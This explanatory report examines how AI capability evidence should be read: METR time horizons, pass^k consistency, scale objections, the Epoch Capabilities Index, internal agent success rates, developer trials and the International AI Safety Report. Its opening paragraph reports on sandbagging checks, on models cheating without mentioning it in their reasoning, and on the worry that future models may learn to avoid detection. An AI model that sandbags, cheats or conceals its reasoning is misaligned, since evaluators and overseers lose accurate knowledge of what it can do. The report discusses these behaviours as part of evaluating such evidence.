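Evaluators look for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a model's reasoning. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, based partly on an AI review of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. This was reasonable evidence in 2025, but finding no signs of sandbagging in a model's reasoning is less reassuring given AISI's finding that models often cheat without mentioning it there. METR also worries that if future models show far fewer bad tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol, they may have learned to avoid detection.

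### Right once or right every time

A model with a 97% success rate could fail on the same 3% of tasks every time or fail on each task 3% of the time. The average is the same, but in the first case a user can learn which tasks to avoid.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, with details such as names or layout changed. The Google researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models, without tools.

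Their measure of consistency, pass^k, is the chance that all of k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If c of n attempts were correct,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four variants, so it is the chance that all 16 answers are right.

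The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. Small differences between models also grew on that score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score (63.0% against 92.4%), although refusals to answer accounted for 4.4 points of that gap.

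A model's score inevitably drops when it has to be right 16 times, but the actual drop is smaller than random errors would produce. If Astra, with 97.8% accuracy, had made its errors at random, it would have got all 16 right in only 70% of families (0.978^16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions they never answered correctly and half from questions they sometimes answered correctly.

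These figures don't give the error rate on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. Misread images were involved in 73% of the wrong answers. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, Astra's strictest score was 98.3%. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised its strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on those questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

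The exam also does not show that the best models are less reliable than people. The human volunteers, who worked without calculators or other aids, got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the top models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly or to try the variants, so we have no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

The closest evidence for agents is a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, cited by Kelly and colleagues, which found that consistency between runs had improved more slowly than average accuracy on several agent benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more consistent than older ones on the CTF, mathematics and coding tasks they could solve. An evaluator who has run each task several times can calculate pass^k from the same results.

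## Is the doubling real, or a product of the scale?

Even with honest runs and a large enough token budget, scores don't measure ability in a natural unit. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, applies this objection to every common measure of AI progress, including METR's time horizon. A gain of ten points, or a doubling of task length, may be a large improvement at one level and a small one at another.

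### Order, intervals and ratios

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values means anything. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may finish a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Length in meters is a ratio scale, but temperature in Celsius is not, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

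Claims about the speed of progress need at least an interval scale. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the models get the scores in the second column below. The last two columns relabel those scores without changing their order.

| Year | Original score | Relabeled as 2^(score ÷ 10) | Relabeled as 10 × √score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 55 |
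| 4 | 40 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 | 50 | 32 | 71 |

The original scores rise by 10 a year. With the labels in the third column, growth accelerates, and with those in the fourth, it slows. If the test only ranks the models, the data can't show which of the three patterns is right.

Task length is on a ratio scale, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but Lewis objects that ability may not be proportional to task length. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If ability is measured in minutes, this update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. It was only 1.3 doublings, however, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Counting doublings is much closer to how anyone would describe the history of AI, but it means measuring ability by the logarithm of the horizon rather than the horizon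 itself.

Lewis also compares METR's horizons with the percentage of METR's tasks that each model solved. The horizon doubles for about every six percentage points gained. The percentage has risen in roughly a straight line, more steeply since 2024, so the same results can look like steady growth in percentages or explosive growth in horizons.

Lewis suggests that the exponential trend comes from how long tasks take people. The time a person needs may rise exponentially as a task gets harder, so steady gains in an AI model's ability would let it do exponentially longer tasks. Studies of human response times give this idea some support, because they usually find that differences in ability multiply the time taken instead of adding a fixed amount. Lewis accepts that whether to describe progress as steady or exponential is partly a matter of interpretation. Either way, the models can do much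 longer tasks than before.

### Does every doubling make a task equally harder?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They used item response theory, the technique that METR's method adapts. In its simplest form, called the Rasch model, the chance of success p depends only on the gap between the two:

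ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. A program can estimate both ability and difficulty from the results alone, because a task that even strong models fail must be hard, and a model that solves such tasks must be strong. The program adjusts both sets of numbers until they fit the results as well as possible. The resulting units have no everyday meaning, so METR ties difficulty to human time.

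Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. They used the same curve for all 26 AI models. In their more detailed version, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family can share part of that difference.

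This version also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task tending to have the same result. If attempts were independent, the standard method would predict that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was merely fitting noise by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. It did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to be certain.

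The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In that flat range, how long a task takes humans hardly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it. Suppose a model solves half of all 3-minute tasks. A METR curve as steep as GPT-5's would predict a success rate of about 13% on 30-minute tasks, but if tasks of the two lengths are about equally difficult, the model should solve nearly half of the 30-minute tasks too. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

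This changes the horizons of GPT-4-era models, sometimes by enough to put them outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, and their fits do not use release dates.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's straight line on a logarithmic plot may therefore be a better record of ability on its tasks than of task length. Ability in these units has grown at a roughly steady rate, and the growth becomes exponential only when ability is converted to hours.

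Using Rasch units partly answers the scale objection, because one extra unit multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on every task. Lewis replies that these units are suitable for measuring how well a model does on questions like those in the test, but that its general ability could rise faster or slower than that.

The relationship between human time and difficulty may also not stay straight for longer tasks. The data Nguyen and Fithian used stop at about 30 hours. Beyond that point, another flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with human time, would make the horizon rise sharply after a small improvement in models, while a steep stretch would make it stall even as models kept improving. The new suite Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 includes tasks long enough for this to matter.

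### Errors that move the horizon but not the slope

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of human times supports the doubling more directly, because the doubling time barely changed even when the horizons shifted a lot. But some of the errors in the human times are less regular. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

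Noise of this kind tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because the tasks with the highest estimated times tend to include those whose times METR overestimated. METR estimated how much this inflates the horizons by adding more noise to the human times, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, but anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction was possible. A 30% cut to only the newest horizons would remove about half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the 4.3-month rate.

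METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's success rates, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks. The highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and most of the alternatives gave less than METR's 12 hours. The choice of tasks can matter more than the fitting method. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few machine learning research problems that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

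The doubling time depends much more on how researchers define the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR timed. A horizon defined this way doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The gap is less strange than it looks. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. If they fall more gradually than a model's, the two curves cross at a small angle, and a slight improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. With fixed slopes, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by

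β(model) / (β(model) − β(human))

doublings. A human curve 72% as steep as the model's would be enough to turn 6.8 months into 1.9. Neither figure is a mistake, but only someone who says which horizon they mean can say how fast "the" horizon is doubling. The crossing point also depends on the human success rate, which METR considers artificially low.

### Other curves and other subjects

METR compared how well three curves fitted the growth of the 50% horizon between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes less time than the last until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date.

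METR did not adopt a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and later levels off. The data showed no sign of leveling off, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This justifies not forecasting a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none. The comparison of curves also used horizons measured in human time, so it can't establish that ability itself grows exponentially.

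METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects, although the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The similar growth rates and AISI's results on cyber tasks both suggest that the doubling isn't peculiar to METR's own tasks.

In a reply published by Transformer, a critic of METR's graph disputes how independent this evidence is. Many of the human times for the other benchmarks are annotators' guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. Shared errors could therefore produce similar trends. Lewis's explanation would also predict similar trends, because the time people need might grow exponentially with difficulty in every subject.

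Time horizons aren't a useful measure for every kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time humans needed was a poor predictor of AI success on METR's video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. Where task length hardly affects success, a slight improvement in a model could greatly lengthen its time horizon.

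Even in a suitable subject, a time horizon describes performance on only one set of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, using both METR's curve and one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two curves gave closely matching rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the horizons depended on which people supplied the times and which problems each model had attempted, so they were not fixed properties of the models.

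### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human time altogether. It combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models on a single scale, although most models have taken only a minority of the tests. According to Lewis, it uses this formula, in which σ is the S-shaped logistic function:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. A third model tested only on a harder benchmark can be placed on the same scale if enough other models have been tested on both.

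The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150, because Epoch AI changed the scale. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months.

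*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives the index better-justified margins of error and a way to compare two models directly. These changes help show whether one model is ahead of another, but not whether a one-point gain near 170 is as much of an improvement as a one-point gain near 150.

Whether the doubling is real depends first on the choice of the logistic function, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%. A straight line would make the first rise more than three times as large as the second. In Epoch AI's own comparison, a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom fitted the scores as well as the logistic function (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data don't show which is right. Lewis thinks this choice matters little for the broad trend, because even replacing the scores with ranks gives a similar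 trend.

Changes in the benchmarks are a bigger problem. Both the ECI and METR's horizon appear to speed up in 2024, but the two may not confirm each other, because the ECI's benchmarks changed around the same time. Those from 2024 or later discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as the older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which the new "reasoning" models were built to do well.

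METR's suite may have a similar boundary between its very short tasks and the longer HCAST ones. If a long task requires ten successful steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the rate for the whole task from about 35% to 60%. Steady improvement per step could therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks.

WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination, shows no such acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, because the same pattern could appear if models really started improving faster and the index measured it correctly. The seam would also explain only one change of slope, not a further speed-up among the long tasks.

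The scale also matters for a more consequential claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes it as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI has also about doubled since October 2025.

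"Twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same gain in capability before and after that date. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well that evidence alone supports the conclusion.

### Which claims need a further assumption?

Rankings are the safest use of these scores, because relabeling a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. Rankings still depend on the mix of tests, since adding hard coding benchmarks to an index favors models that are good at coding. Claims about speed also depend on the distances between scores, which relabeling can change.

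| Claim | What it assumes beyond accurate scores |
|---|---|
| One model is better than another at this kind of task | The gap is larger than the margin of error |
| The horizon on these tasks doubles every few months | Errors in the human times don't change systematically with task length |
| The horizon will reach 200 hours in 2027 | The trend continues on longer tasks |
| Models began improving faster in 2024 | A point or a doubling represented the same improvement before and after |
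| AI ability is growing exponentially | Ability is proportional to task length |

The evidence for the second claim is good, at least for tasks that take up to about a day. The fourth claim is plausible but unproven, and the fifth depends on the choice of unit, which we can't settle with a benchmark.

A forecast of the horizon, like the third claim, doesn't require that choice. A company that wants to know when agents will complete 200-hour software tasks can extend the trend in hours without deciding whether a 200-hour agent is five times as capable as a 40-hour one. But it does need to know whether its own projects resemble the tasks in METR's suite.

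## Do the scores predict real work and future progress?

Unlike most work, test tasks are self-contained, come with complete instructions and have results that a program can score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original version of their study, Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear." Since then, AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete the work of the companies' own researchers, and METR has run trials with working software developers.

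### The case against METR's graph

Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin builds on the list in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work. Agents never have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks involve a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

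Kwa and colleagues also scored each task longer than a minute for "messiness", based on 16 such factors. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the study's main result. But it applies only to models released up to early 2025. Messier tasks may also be longer, so length may partly explain the low success rates.

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human completion times. METR found most of its participants through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It also paid participants by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, which Witkin argues gave them a reason to work slowly. But working slowly increases earnings only if there is no other paid task to do, and METR's participants could leave one task for another.

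The participants' lack of context is a more serious problem, because METR's own staff did some of the same work 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin argues that this affects the trend as well as the individual horizons. Everyone needs about the same time for a two-second task, but an expert might finish a long one far sooner than a newcomer. If experts were ten times faster on 12-hour tasks and no faster on two-second ones, the growth from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 would shrink from 14.4 doublings to 11.1. The average doubling time would rise from 5.8 months to 7.6, so growth would be slower but still fast.

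Witkin also predicted that the margins of error would be enormous if they accounted for the small number of human attempts. When ErnestScribbler later included that uncertainty, the intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%. However, no such calculation can correct for an unrepresentative group of participants.

Contamination is harder to dismiss. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. When METR later left out its public tasks, most models' horizons barely changed, though Opus 4.6's became considerably shorter. METR left out far fewer tasks than Witkin suspects of contamination, so its test doesn't settle whether contamination inflates the strongest models' horizons.

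One reader commented under the article that critics should write down exactly where they expect the trend to fail. Some commentators had predicted that it would not extend beyond software, which the reader thinks is probably wrong given METR's results in other subjects. Another reader argued that the exact task lengths hardly matter if growth is exponential. Both defend the trend, but an employer deciding what to delegate also needs to know whether the measured task lengths apply to work outside the test.

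### Success rates inside OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed, without anyone stepping in, the tasks its researchers gave them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

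Nobody timed a person on these tasks or wrote tests for them in advance. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company made such estimates then. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

That exclusion probably removes much of the open-ended work that critics say benchmarks neglect, because success on such work is hardest to judge. If a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes, the true success rate in October could have been anywhere from 35% to 60%.

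Researchers also changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about which tasks to hand over. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If researchers switched a fifth of their delegated tasks from that kind of coding to checks on training runs, the overall success rate would rise by about 11 points with no change in the model. The actual rise on two- to four-hour tasks was 23 points.

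OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift, because agents were doing notably more run monitoring and technical help than in January. But researchers were also giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The figures therefore don't show how much of the rise came from better models.

The scores also exclude what agents achieve with help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, so counting assisted successes would have more than doubled the success rate on those tasks. However, the researchers OpenAI interviewed in the autumn criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop."

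How much researchers use agents is a poor guide to the quality of the agents' results. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, but that figure can include work that nobody keeps. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That suggests they find agents valuable, although the trade was hypothetical.

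### Are the extrapolated horizons 33 to 41 times too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons at 80% reliability. These are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, comparing the same models.

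Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. They are less informative than the ratios of 33 and 41, because the best model may have belonged to another company.

Both sides of the 33-fold comparison with OpenAI are plausible. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, Naam's converted horizon must be about 6.6 hours. METR's November update put recent models at roughly 40 hours for 50% reliability, and 80% horizons in the original study were four to six times shorter, which would mean 7 to 10 hours. As for OpenAI's figure, fitting METR's curve to the company's two October success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. (This treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8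 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.)

However, the two horizons measure different things. METR's task lengths are based on people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference METR found between its contractors and its staff would explain much of the gap. Dividing 33 and 41 by 5 and by 18 leaves a gap of very roughly 2 to 8 times.

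The reasons for failure also differ. METR removes tasks it finds broken or badly explained, while a researcher may give an agent vague instructions or an idea that can't work. Naam lists "impossible tasks" among the objections to the comparison. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even the best model's 80% horizon would fall to zero. OpenAI's measure also doesn't credit an agent that succeeds after a researcher steps in.

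These differences make the internal data a poor test of whether METR measured its own tasks correctly. But unclear requests and failed ideas are a normal part of research, so the internal figures are a better guide to what work a company can delegate to AI without supervision. Naam is right that a six-hour horizon on METR's scale doesn't mean six hours of ordinary work.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on using 80% reliability. The same rough calculation for March gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, so that horizon had hardly grown by October. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. That is close to the growth METR measures, though changes in which tasks researchers delegate may have affected it. Two success rates per month are too few for a precise estimate, but OpenAI's data seem to agree with METR's trend at 50%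 reliability and conflict with it at 80%.

### Do developers finish sooner?

An agent that often fails on its own might still help a person work faster. METR tested this in trials with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

Developers also estimated beforehand how long each task would take without AI. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, METR appears to have used a regression of the form

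ln(actual time) = a + b × ln(estimated time) + c × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not).

The estimates correct for differences in task length. The effect of AI on working time is e^c − 1, so a c of −0.2 would mean that tasks took about 18% less time with AI.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although leading models at the time had time horizons of about an hour or more. To look for an explanation, METR (2025) gave agents similar repository tasks with the software environment already set up. The agents produced patches that passed their tests but still needed substantial work before anyone could merge them.

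METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

By then, developers had become so used to AI that many didn't want to work without it, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. A trial without such tasks will miss the largest time savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

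Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers left tasks unfinished when METR didn't allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble reporting how long a task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It thinks the estimated time savings are probably too low. Neither trial covers the models released later in 2026.

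Asking people how much time they save isn't a reliable substitute. METR had earlier found such estimates hard to trust, and METR (2026) raised this problem when it reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It also criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese version of its research notes, describes a newer design that METR piloted in November 2026. All participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could hold back a task. However, the design measures the benefit of a better model, not the benefit of having AI at all, and a single task can't represent a developer's whole job.

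### Have cyberattacks increased?

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This suggests that high scores on security tests have not quickly led to more successful attacks.

This is evidence against a surge, but not against a modest increase. If there were normally 100 recorded incidents a month, chance alone could move a three-month total of 300 up or down by about 34, so a 10% rise (30 incidents) could easily go unnoticed. Real incidents often come in clusters, which would make a small rise even harder to detect.

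The test scores could also be accurate even though the number of incidents has stayed flat. AISI measures what models can do with their safeguards off, while most attackers have to get around the safeguards or use weaker open-weight models. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Victims may take months to discover an intrusion. A count also gives a minor incident the same weight as a disastrous one. Epoch AI's result came only a few weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's hardest network.

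### Forecasting scores and forecasting effects

Forecasting a benchmark score is easier than forecasting what the score will mean for work or security, because an evaluator eventually publishes the answer. But score forecasts can still go wrong. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, and by March she judged that much too low. She had started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours for that date, and she added only a few more because growth might have sped up.

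Her main mistake was to give too much weight to the slower trend. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, Opus 4.5's five hours would grow to about 41 hours by the end of the year, very close to the working week that METR reported in November.

Another early-2026 forecast, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no sign of a slowdown, but its uncertainty interval is too wide to rule out a slight one.

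Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts of scores over a single year can be very accurate, as the median prediction for FrontierMath in 2025 was.

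Todd's review also included a revenue forecast. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. People can therefore underestimate AI's effects as well as its test scores. But revenue is unusually easy to measure, and it doesn't show how much more work customers get done.

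Experts disagree about what effect AI has already had on AI research. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027.

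Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration." But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and it said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in several ways. METR also measured the speedup on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, so its results don't show that research with less clearly defined goals has sped up as much.

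Lifland and colleagues decided that their own forecasts were too slow. Eleven days later, Naam published the opposite conclusion, that influential forecasts run far ahead of reality. Lifland and colleagues relied on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam relied on how often agents at OpenAI and Google completed the work people gave them. Both sets of measurements could be accurate, because a company can build better models faster while its agents still fail at most half-day tasks without help.

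## How do international assessments summarise the results?

Governments can't follow every benchmark, so researchers write summaries for them. The best known is the International AI Safety Report. The chapters of its 2026 edition describe the results on mathematics, coding and cybersecurity fairly carefully, but the short statements at the front leave out conditions that change their meaning, and one statement about cybersecurity mixes up two competitions.

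### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

World leaders asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. A team of more than 30 people writes it.

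*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an advisory panel whose members represent 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Each government or organization nominates its own expert. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. The list includes China but not the United States, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies.

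The nominees give technical feedback, and the writers decide whether to use it. Senior advisers, civil society groups and companies also review a draft. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. The UK government publishes the report, and staff from AISI and from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run its secretariat.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. How urgent that choice seems depends partly on how the report describes what AI can already do.

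### From January 2025 to February 2026

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Its writers considered it hard "to reliably estimate and describe the capabilities of general-purpose AI", as quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). That paper criticises the report for concentrating on technical ways of reducing risk, and points out that reliability isn't the same as safety. In the cyber tests, for example, an agent could break into a network on every attempt, and so be very reliable, without being safe.

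By autumn 2025, the first edition's evidence was almost a year old. Bengio explained that AI was moving too fast for one report a year, and that shorter "key updates" would cover the most important changes between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of these updates, was published in October and reported gains on competition mathematics, capture-the-flag and long coding tasks. The full edition of February 2026 restated most of them.

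| Subject | October 2025 update | February 2026 edition | Evidence cited in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Five of six problems solved "under competition-like conditions" | The same in the chapter; "gold-medal performance" in the summary | News article in *Nature* |
| Coding | 50% success on some tasks that take people over two hours | The same in the chapter; "about half an hour" in the summary | METR |
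| Cybersecurity | One AI system found 77% of planted flaws | One agent found 77% of flaws and ranked in the top 5% of over 400 teams | DARPA, a US defense research agency |

The October update also reports a score of over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, up from about 40% in late 2024 and almost zero at the start of that year. It takes this figure from Epoch AI's independent tests, which is more cautious than using the highest published score at the time, 74.9%.

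They also report lower scores alongside these. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company. On open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. A government official who read only the SWE-bench figure would have thought agents much more capable of office work.

### Half an hour or several hours?

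According to the list of key developments that opens the February edition, AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The press release for the same edition, in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The two task lengths seem to differ by a factor of about five.

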